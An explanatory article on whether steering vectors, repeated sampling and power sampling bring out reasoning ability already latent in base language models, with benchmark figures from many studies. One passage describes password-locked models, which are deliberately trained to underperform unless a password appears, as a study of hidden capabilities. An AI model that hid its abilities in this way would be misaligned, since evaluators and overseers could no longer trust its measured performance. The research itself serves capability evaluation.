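# Can editing a base language model's internal representations bring out reasoning ability it already has?

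## What it means for a model to have an ability it does not show

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a large collection of documents, which produces a *base model*. Most developers then train the network further, for example on worked solutions, and the resulting models score much higher on mathematics tests. Researchers disagree about whether this further training adds a new ability or mostly brings out one that was already there. One way to find out is to leave the base model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers set by training) unchanged and alter the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it runs. If the model then solves problems it used to fail, some of the ability was probably already in the weights. How much depends on what the change itself contributed and on what "having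 an ability" means.

A model can fail or succeed at the same problems, with the same weights, depending on the prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 in four formats. The model solved 0.0% of them when the prompt described a conversation with an assistant who thinks before answering. It solved 50.6% in a chat format that asks for step-by-step reasoning, 61.6% after four solved examples, and 69.0% when given only the question. Testing only the first format would have suggested that the model could not do mathematics.

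A change inside the network can have a similar effect. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school word problems. It scored 24.5% when prompted for the answer alone and 79.3% when prompted for reasoning. With the answer-only prompt and one internal change at the first step of the answer, it scored 73.3%. This model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the result alone does not show that the same would happen in a base model.

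### How a model runs, and what an edit changes

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. The list for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*; in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B it has 1,536 entries. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens (attention), then transforms each token's list separately, and adds the results to the existing list. *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich, 2025) therefore describes the layers as reading from and writing to one running sum, the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the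 model again.

Each token passes through the same fixed number of layers, so a model that must answer at once can do only a little computation. A *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps written out before the final answer, gives the model more passes through the layers and a place to keep partial results. A *direct prompt* asks for the answer without these steps. In the Llama experiment, answers averaged 17 tokens with the direct prompt and 234 when the prompt asked for reasoning.

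An *edit* is any change to these internal numbers during a run that leaves the weights alone. The simplest has the form

h' = h + αv

where h is the hidden state at some chosen layer and token, v is a *steering vector* (a fixed list of numbers, as long as h), α is a single number that sets the strength, and h' is what the following layers receive in place of h. A negative α pushes the opposite way, and too large an α produces nonsense. The formula leaves open where to apply the edit. He and colleagues changed one layer at the first generated token only, whereas Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, add a vector at every layer throughout the answer and rescale the sum so that the hidden state keeps its original length. Nor does the label on a vector guarantee its effect. Højer and colleagues built theirs to point from poor reasoning towards good, and on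 word problems Mistral-7B-Instruct improved when α was negative.

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022, when Wei and colleagues put worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) replaced the examples with an instruction to reason and compared 16 templates for that instruction. Activation steering, which adds vectors to a model's hidden states, followed in 2023 with work by Turner and colleagues and by Zou and colleagues. Researchers first applied it mostly to tone, honesty and safety, and later to reasoning.

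### Which model is under test

Much confusion in this literature comes from the word "base". He et al. use it for the models they edit, but several of these are *instruct models*, which are base models further trained to follow instructions. A *thinking model* has been further trained to write long reasoning before it answers, and it can be either RL-trained or distilled. An *RL-trained* model has gone through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct final answers. A *distilled* model has learned to imitate reasoning that a stronger model wrote. The difference matters here because reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, while distillation brings in text from outside.

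The term "base model" describes the training task more than the training documents, so even a true base model may have seen a good deal of instruction-like text. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math included questions joined to their answers in its first training stage, which would explain why it did best on bare questions. DeepSeek-V3-Base seldom answered bare questions, and it seemed to them a nearly pure base model.

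### The tests and the yardstick

Five benchmarks recur in the experiments:

- GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, all grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 taken from secondary-school competitions.
- AMC 2023, in its usual form, has 40 problems from that year's American Mathematics Competitions.
- AIME, the invitational round for the best AMC entrants, has 30 problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
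- GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each, so that guessing earns about 25%.

One more correct answer is worth 0.08 percentage points on GSM8K and 3.3 on AIME.

To compare an edit with training, researchers often report the *gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (edited model − base model) / (thinking model − base model)

with each term a score on the same benchmark. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, give a typical case. On MATH-500 the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 39.1%, its edited version 55.2% and an RL-trained version 58.6%. The edit gained 16.1 points of a possible 19.5, or about 83%. The ratio hides the size of the gain, however. For a model a third as large they report 95%, which came from a rise of 8.9 points, and for a 32-billion-parameter model 60%,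 from a rise of 20.7.

### Four senses of "present"

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the lack of a rigorous conception of capabilities among the field's open problems. People who write that a base model has an ability rely on one of four kinds of evidence, and often do not say which.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers well across representative inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply what the model lacks. For translating single French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

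**At least one of many samples shows the ability.** The program can pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs. *Pass@1* is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k is. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries on average has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. With unlimited attempts, the criterion becomes empty. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with an imaginary program that emits tokens uniformly at random. Given enough tries, it prints every correct solution, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) addresses this problem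 with two thresholds on p. It counts a problem as impossible for the model if p is below the lower threshold. If p is above the upper threshold, whose placement remains a choice, it counts success as a stable ability rather than a lucky guess.

Balasubramanian and colleagues call an ability latent if steering or prompting can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. *Foundational Challenges* also describes a broader view, that a model can add if any circuit inside it (a group of connected components) performs addition, even if that circuit is never active in ordinary use. On this view, an edit might work by switching the circuit on.

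**Brief further training can reveal an ability the model already has.** A very small amount of training presumably cannot teach much. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance difference between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Because this training changes the model's weights, the result serves as a point of comparison for edits to internal representations.

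### Why the four can disagree

Sampling can find the correct solution to the once-in-a-hundred problem even if no prompt makes that solution likely. Greenblatt and colleagues built a case where training brought out an ability that ordinary prompts did not. They trained capable models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Ordinary prompts then produced only the weak performance, although the models had the stronger ability by construction. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of it. Someone without the password would have been wrong to infer from failed prompts that the ability was absent. This has happened outside such experiments too. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes brought out latent abilities long after a model's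 release.

Whether a model looks capable after a short training run can also depend on the kind of training. Reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward, and Liu and colleagues point out that a model which never samples a correct solution provides none. Training on demonstrations doesn't need correct attempts from the model, so a short run of it may make a model look capable when a short run of reinforcement learning would not.

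A prompt can only put the network into states that some text produces, whereas an added vector can produce states that no text would. An edit might therefore bring out an ability where every prompt fails. But a single fixed vector can also fail where a well-written prompt succeeds, because the prompt affects each layer and token differently, so the vector's failure is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

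Harding and Sharadin identify a model with the function that its architecture and parameters compute, and they treat prompts and sampling methods as background conditions. An edit changes that computation partway through, so by their standard the edited network is at least arguably a different model. Anyone who claims that the *base* model had the ability therefore has to show that the edit did not supply it.

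They also offer a test for accidental successes. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer "What is 23 + 34?" correctly without adding anything. If the model really adds, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded. Few benchmark scores come with such a check.

### How much comes in from outside

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe their method as training-free. Every edit is training-free in the sense that the model's weights stay fixed, but this depends partly on what counts as a weight. Adding the same vector to every token at a layer does the same thing as a bias term, which is a weight. The methods differ in the information used to construct the vector and to decide whether to use it.

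Editing adds the least outside information when researchers compute the edit by averaging hidden states over examples. Højer and colleagues ran the model on two sets of prompts, took the hidden states from each, and used either the average difference or the main direction in which the differences vary as the vector v. They used 400 prompts for GSM8K. The outside information comes from sorting the examples into two sets, plus whatever researchers add when they try several layers and strengths and keep the best.

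Optimisation adds an explicit goal. *Model Whisper* (2025) adjusts a vector until the model's next-token predictions become more certain, without using any correct answers. It places this vector in front of the input rather than adding it to a hidden state. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025) first trains a classifier on hidden states. Then, as the base model generates text, the method moves any state the classifier rejects towards the accepted side, with a penalty for large moves. The classifier's training examples also come from outside the model.

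*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train only the steering vectors. The model samples several solutions to each problem and receives a reward based on the answer key. This is the same kind of procedure that produces RL-trained models, but it trains far fewer parameters.

An edit adds the most outside information when a model already trained to reason guides it. Venhoff and colleagues run a thinking model beside the base model. Wherever the two would write different tokens, the thinking model's hidden state determines which of 5 to 15 vectors to add to the base model's activations. The vectors are trained to make the base model predict the thinking model's tokens.

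A vector computed with simple arithmetic can still carry a lot of information. Balasubramanian and colleagues made one by summarizing the differences between Qwen3-4B-Base and its further-trained version. When they mapped it into the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%. The larger model received no further training, but the vector contains the results of a full training run on the smaller one.

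Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to count such information for ordinary training. They add up the bits needed to encode each training label before the model has learned from it, then subtract the bits the trained model would need to encode the same number of new labels. For example, a label with four equally likely values takes two bits to encode. A model that predicts perfectly after one example has absorbed two bits, while one that guesses at random for 500 examples before learning the rule has absorbed about 1,000. *Bits That Count* applies this measure and finds that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance.

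A similar rough count works for the information in an edit. A vector of 1,536 numbers at 16 bits each holds at most about 25,000 bits. If researchers fix the vector before the test, it is the same for every question and cannot contain the answers to questions that were not used to make it. A guiding model, however, reads each question before choosing vectors for it. One choice among 15 vectors carries up to 3.9 bits, so 60 choices in a 1,000-token answer could convey about 230 bits about that problem, and an AIME answer takes only ten bits to specify. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions, with so few vectors, carry too little information to dictate correct answers token by token. That may well be right, but the count alone does not establish it, since a guide could help a great deal without dictating anything.

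## What sampling a base model many times reveals

The simplest evidence that a base model can do more than it usually does comes from asking it the same question many times and grading every answer. This needs no access to hidden states. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92.5%.

In practice nobody knows the 2%. Researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate

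pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all selections of k samples that contain no correct answer. Suppose that one of four samples is correct and k is 2. Three of the six possible pairs include the correct sample, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% straight into the formula for independent attempts would give 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, and estimates made that way come out too low on average. The counting method is right on average because every pair is itself a fair draw of two attempts. It remains noisy when k equals n, since there is then only one selection to count.

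A benchmark score averages pass@k over problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly at larger k. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves each problem on half of its attempts also scores 50% with one attempt, but 99.9% with ten.

### Base models and their RL-trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this difference to ask whether reinforcement learning gives a model new solutions or makes existing ones more frequent. For mathematics, they compared each of five base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) with a version that other groups had RL-trained directly from it. They used six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and drew up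 to 128 samples per problem on the easier sets and up to 1,024 on AMC and AIME.

With few attempts, the RL-trained models did better. The base models caught up after tens to hundreds of attempts and usually passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem. The sets of problems that the base and RL-trained models solved also overlapped almost completely. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

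Base models do not always overtake their trained versions when sampled many times. When Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, all six trained models still beat the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, scoring 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. On held-out olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, the base model scored 69.1%, within the six models' range of 67.0% to 69.7%. The loss was clearer with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450 of one run, pass@1 on the olympiad problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

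The base model's rise on MATH-500, from 34.5% on one attempt to 96.2% within 256, matters more to the question of hidden ability than which model scores higher at k = 256. Part of that rise is due to format. The prompts contained no worked examples, and without them base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. Repeated sampling also gives the model more chances to avoid these failures.

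*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same pattern in a newer model. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.3% of 120 AIME problems on one attempt, and its RL-trained version solved 19.8%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the RL-trained version 61.4%.

Some training raises pass@k even at large k, so a finding of equal coverage is informative. Yue and colleagues also tested a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's throughout. Distillation seems to have added solutions that the base model rarely or never produced, and other researchers report that longer reinforcement learning can do so too.

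They also computed the probability that the base model assigned to answers written by the RL-trained model. These answers resembled the more probable part of the base model's own output. This agrees with the pass@k results, but the comparison covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

### How many of the successes are guesses

A program that answered every AIME problem with a random whole number from 0 to 999 would hit the correct answer to about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, random guessing would hit the correct answer to about 99% of the questions within 16 attempts. A language model can guess better than this because the wording of a problem often narrows the range of plausible answers. A high pass@k on such tests may therefore come partly from wrong reasoning that happened to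 reach the right answer.

Yue and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. One comes from programming, where a solution has to pass automatic tests and guessing almost never works. There too, the model without reinforcement learning caught up as k grew. But the coding comparison used an instruct model and a distilled model rather than base models, because open projects usually start reinforcement learning for code from such models. The coding result therefore answers the objection about guessing, but it doesn't show that a true base model has the ability.

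Their other reply comes from reading the reasoning. For each model, they took the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with an average accuracy above zero but below 5%, and read every answer that ended in the correct number. The base model had 25 such problems and solved 24 of them at least once by valid reasoning. The RL-trained model also had 25, and solved 23 of them at least once by valid reasoning.

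For AIME 2024, the researchers first asked Qwen2.5-7B for answers without any reasoning. They dropped the problems it got right at least once but in under 5% of tries, since those looked guessable, which left 18 of the 30. The base model solved seven of these in fewer than 5% of attempts. One case was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one valid chain of thought. The RL-trained model had valid reasoning for four out of six.

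These counts make pure luck an unlikely explanation for most of the successes on GSM8K. The AIME counts are too small to give a good estimate of the rate, and chains of thought can be hard to judge. The paper prints one of the correct AIME responses in full, for a counting problem about the residents of a town. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, when the sum is 2,024. It then subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905. The two errors cancel, and the model arrives at the correct answer, 73. Its method is sound despite these errors, so whether it "could solve" the problem depends on whether solving it requires correct arithmetic throughout.

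### Finding good samples without an answer key

Computing pass@k requires an answer key to identify the correct samples. To be practical, an edit to the model's internal representations, or any other method, would have to make correct samples common without an answer key. Some methods partly achieve this by changing only how each token is chosen.

An early example is *chain-of-thought decoding*, which Wang and Zhou proposed in 2024. Always choosing the most likely next token often makes a base model answer without reasoning. Wang and Zhou kept the prompt the same but started a separate answer from each of the few most likely first tokens, then continued each with the most likely next token. Some of these openings led the model to work through the problem in steps. When it did, it usually gave the tokens of its final answer a wider probability margin over the alternatives, and the method could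 use that margin to choose among the answers. Later work on fixed opening cues also relies on how much the first token can change the rest of the answer.

Chain-of-thought decoding branches only once. *Power sampling*, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, introduced for reasoning, reconsiders the answer at many points. Let p(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer x, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The method aims to draw answers from a new distribution:

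π(x) = p(x)^α / Z

Here α is a number above 1, and Z is the sum of p(x)^α over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. With α = 4, the value used for reasoning, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method assumes that answers with a high probability under the base model are more often correct.

Power sampling resembles sampling at a low *temperature*, a common setting that makes likely tokens even likelier. Temperature ¼ also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with token A, which leads to a single solution with probability 0.40, or with token B, which leads to three solutions with probability 0.20 each. Sampling at temperature ¼ raises the two tokens' probabilities, 0.40 and 0.60, to the fourth power and chooses A only 16% of the time. Power sampling raises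 the probabilities of the four complete solutions instead, and chooses A 84% of the time. It favours tokens with at least one very probable continuation over tokens with many less probable ones.

Nobody can compute Z, because it adds up every possible text. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, an old method from statistics, gets around this by using only the ratio between two texts, in which Z cancels. In Karan and Du's version, the program does the following:

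1. It writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature ¼.
2. It picks a random position in everything written so far and rewrites the text from there to the end of the block.
3. It replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]), and otherwise keeps x. Here q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. This term corrects for the fact that some rewrites come up more often than others.
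4. After ten proposed rewrites it moves on to the next block.

For an answer of typical length on MATH-500, the program generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du compared the results with those of models they had RL-trained on mathematics problems. HumanEval, in the table below, is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Base model and test | Temperature 1 | Temperature ¼ | Power sampling | RL-trained |
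|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling closed about 87% of the accuracy gap between the base and RL-trained models for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 86% for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of this came from lowering the temperature, since setting it to ¼ closed 67% and 54% of the gap on its own, with no extra computation. On programming, power sampling beat the RL-trained models, whose RL training covered only mathematics.

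Karan and Du also plotted pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Power sampling scored higher than the base model at small k and about the same at large k. One would expect this from a method that makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

### Faster samplers, and why they work

Several groups published faster versions in 2026. *Scalable Power Sampling* replaces the repeated rewriting with short trial continuations that estimate how promising each candidate token is. It runs about 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than ordinary sampling but up to ten times faster than the Metropolis–Hastings version. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues skip blocks in which the model was nearly certain of every token and start rewrites close to the tokens it was uncertain about. They report speedups of up to 12.6 times, and 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

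In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) start rewrites where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. To check that these points matter, they kept the text before a chosen position and had the model write 16 new continuations. The number of different final answers was 63% of the number of continuations after large rises in uncertainty, and 47% where there was little or no rise. The final answer thus depends more on some tokens than on others, so the benefit of an edit could depend on where in the answer it is made.

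It is less clear that the formula π(x) explains the improvement. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) examined Power-SMC, a sampler by Azizi and colleagues that writes many partial answers in parallel and regularly replaces the improbable ones with copies of the probable ones. In a run with 64 partial answers, about eight carried nearly all the weight after 64 tokens, and by the end all 64 descended from six beginnings, which is too few to represent the target distribution. The Metropolis–Hastings version had a similar problem. At high α, it accepted almost only rewrites that made the text more probable, so it moved towards probable answers and then stayed there.

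Talwar and colleagues then tried a much cruder rule, which generated 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. With Qwen2.5-7B this scored 70.0% on MATH-500, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for temperature ¼ alone. They also tried to train the base model to match π(x) closely, but it collapsed into very short answers. Each added token can only lower a text's probability, so the true target favours short answers. The practical samplers seem to avoid this partly because they never reach their target. The improvement probably comes from the simpler step of preferring answers to which the model already gives high probability.

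That preference can also favor a wrong answer. In the earlier example, if the three solutions with probability 0.20 reach the correct answer and the one with 0.40 reaches a wrong one, the correct answer wins a majority vote over many samples by 60% to 40%. Power sampling with α = 4 raises the wrong solution's share to 84%, so the wrong answer wins. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) measured this effect in nine combinations of model and benchmark, and found that switching to power sampling lowered the accuracy of majority voting in seven of them, by up to 18.5 points.

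### Power sampling on harder problems

The most direct test of power sampling on hard mathematics gave it little support. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base, with α = 4, ten rewrites per block, and answers of up to 8,192 tokens. They compared it with ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 and with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

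On AIME 2024, power sampling solved 9.6%, ordinary sampling 10.0% and greedy decoding 16.7%. On AIME 2025, the scores were 13.8%, 9.6% and 13.3%. The RL-trained model scored about 23% in both years. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling scored below both ordinary sampling and greedy decoding in both years. Each greedy score is rough because it comes from a single run on 30 problems, but power sampling showed no gains like those on MATH-500.

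The long answers caused some of the trouble. Under power sampling, the share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is highly predictable, so a method that favors probable text may well produce more of it.

Even on MATH-500, power sampling improved Qwen3-4B-Base only from 71.1% to 73.5%, about 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Karan and Du reported large gains, and much of the difference is probably due to the baseline. They compared against sampling at temperature 1, where a base model does worst, while Zhang and colleagues compared against sampling at 0.6.

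Zhou and colleagues did find gains on AIME 2026, where their sampler raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 3.2% to 10.3% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 4.8% to 13.1%. Their baseline also used temperature 1, but this explains only part of the disagreement, because lowering the temperature to ¼ raised either model's score to only 6.4%. The two studies also used different exam years, samplers and length limits. So far, power sampling clearly helps on problems of medium difficulty and may add one or two correct answers per AIME exam.

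### What is left for an edit to do

These results support the case for edits because they show that a base model can already produce correct solutions to many problems it usually fails. Guessing accounts for some of the successes on AIME, but it explains little of the rise from 34.5% to 96.2% on MATH-500, where many answers are expressions that are hard to guess.

The model still has to select the correct solution. Making a solution with a probability of 2% nearly certain takes about 5.6 bits of information (log₂ 50). In a pass@k test, this information comes from the answer key, after the solutions have been sampled. In power sampling, it comes from the model's own probabilities, and the program has to generate and compare many alternatives to obtain it. A fixed steering vector cannot provide this information because it is the same for every problem.

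Such a vector can help only if correct attempts at different problems share some feature that shifting the hidden state makes more likely. They might all write out the steps, for example, or check a result before giving it. But if one attempt succeeds because it happened to use a proof by induction, and another because it avoided a multiplication error, there may be no single direction that separates both from the failures. Repeated sampling cannot settle whether such a shared feature exists, because it produces only the finished text. However, it gives researchers good and bad attempts at the same problem by the same model, and they can compare the hidden states behind them.

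## Directions computed by comparing two kinds of text

To make the simplest kind of steering vector, researchers collect two sets of texts that differ in one main respect, such as whether the answers include intermediate steps, and subtract the model's average hidden state on one set from its average on the other. This takes a few hundred texts and no training.

### Building the vector

The procedure has four steps:

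1. Choose a set of positive texts, which show the wanted property, and a set of negative texts, which lack it.
2. Run the model on every text and record the hidden state at one layer and one token. Most researchers use the last token, because its state can draw on everything before it.
3. Average the states in each set and subtract the negative average from the positive one.
4. When the model answers a new question, add a multiple of the result to its hidden state at the same layer.

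Written as a formula, the *difference of means* is

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

where h(x) is the recorded state for text x, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative texts.

Suppose that hidden states had only two entries, and that researchers recorded them after a careful and a hasty answer to each of three questions:

| Question | Careful answer | Hasty answer | Difference |
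|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (1, 3) | (4, −2) |
| 3 | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Average | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |

The vector v is (3, 1). If the state on a new question is (2, 1) and the strength α is 0.5, the next layer receives (2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (3.5, 1.5).

Some researchers use *principal component analysis* instead, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. Applied to the differences dᵢ between paired texts, it gives the vector w of length 1 that maximises

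Σ [w · (dᵢ − d̄)]²

where d̄ is the average difference. The hope is that the differences vary mostly along the direction that separates the two kinds of text. In the example they do not. After subtracting the average, the three differences are (−1, 3), (1, −3) and (0, 0), so the first component is (1, −3)/√10, or about (0.32, −0.95). This is at right angles to v, and moving along it does nothing, on average, to turn a hasty state into a careful one. If the software leaves out the subtraction of d̄, the first component is (3, 1)/√10, which is parallel to v.

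The sign of the principal component is also arbitrary. The vectors (−0.32, 0.95) and (0.32, −0.95) fit the formula equally well, so someone has to choose which direction is positive.

### Correct answers against random characters

Højer and colleagues tried both methods and got different vectors. Most of their reported results use the principal component. For positive texts, they used problems the model had solved. Negative texts were harder to find. Asking the model for a wrong answer worked poorly, perhaps because giving a wrong answer on request can itself take good reasoning. They instead used the model's own mistakes and strings of random characters. They describe the random strings as more a point of reference than a natural opposite.

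The researchers tested two true base models, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, on a single task. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to", the model should continue with "Mary". They added the vector at the middle layer and tried strengths from −1 to 1. Accuracy improved slightly, and the average probability of the correct name barely changed. The edit worked mainly on sentences that introduced the two names in one particular order, so the researchers suspected that the vector encoded the position of the name.

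The scoring also limits what this result can show. The researchers compared scores only among tokens that were answers somewhere in the dataset, and counted the model as correct if the right one scored highest. This avoids penalising a small model for wordy output, but an edit can raise accuracy by changing how a few names rank, even if the model would have written some other word. Neither Pythia model could do the harder tasks well enough to test.

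The researchers ran those tasks on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is not a base model. One was a deduction task from bAbI, a collection of simple artificial questions. For example, mice are afraid of wolves and Gertrude is a mouse, so what is Gertrude afraid of? The researchers also scored this task over a restricted list, and the vector raised accuracy. On GSM8K, the model wrote full solutions, and applying the vector at some negative strengths raised accuracy. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the model had to find the total. The unedited model answered 2.5. With α = −2.6, it first worked out that half of two is one, then answered 3.

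The researchers plotted accuracy on the GSM8K test questions over a wide range of strengths and then singled out the best one. The curve was jagged, so neighbouring strengths could give quite different results. A search like this will usually find some value that beats α = 0 by luck, and a jagged curve makes this more likely.

Their most interesting result is that the vectors transferred between tasks. A vector built from bAbI raised GSM8K accuracy almost as much as one built from GSM8K, and the GSM8K vector helped on bAbI. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures something common to solving both tasks. Where the comparison text was random characters, the transfer could have a less interesting explanation. Both vectors would contain the difference between ordinary text and noise, which would be much the same for any two tasks but has little to do with reasoning.

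They also measured how far the edit changed the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They expected the divergence to grow in proportion to α, but on the simpler tasks it grew with the square of α. A small push in almost any direction has this effect, so we can learn little about this particular direction from the curve. In a plain-language summary, *Improving reasoning in language models via representation engineering*, Højer cautiously describes the result as a change in "perceived" reasoning ability.

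### When the sign depends on the task

Subtracting v helped on GSM8K, but if v runs from failed to successful reasoning, adding it should help and subtracting it should hurt. This may be only because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Software can fix the sign by checking which side the positive texts fall on, but Højer and colleagues don't mention doing this. If the sign was right, the model did better when the edit moved its internal states away from those it had on problems it solved. In that case, "reasoning direction" would describe how they built the vector, not what it does.

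Choosing the sign freely also weakens the evidence. If researchers try both signs, any direction, even a random one, has two chances to help, and it has many more if they also try dozens of strengths. A fair comparison would run the same search on random vectors of the same length. Højer and colleagues report no such comparison.

The sign of the vector has a clearer meaning in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). They compared questions that need working out, such as (5 + 2) × 3, with questions that need only recall, such as the capital of the United States. They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. GPT-4o then rated how much reasoning each question needed in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They added the vector on reasoning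 questions and subtracted it on recall questions, after tuning its strength on separate validation questions. They report that four models improved on both kinds. Because adding and subtracting the vector help with different kinds of question, someone still has to specify the kind before the method can be applied.

This study examined both the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo-2-7B. In all eight models, most reasoning questions fell on the positive side of the direction and most recall questions on the negative side. In the Llama base model, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

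Hong and colleagues suggest that the direction forms during pretraining. That seems likely, since detecting whether a question calls for a calculation helps a model predict text. But detecting this is much easier than doing the calculation correctly, so the direction alone is weak evidence of a hidden ability.

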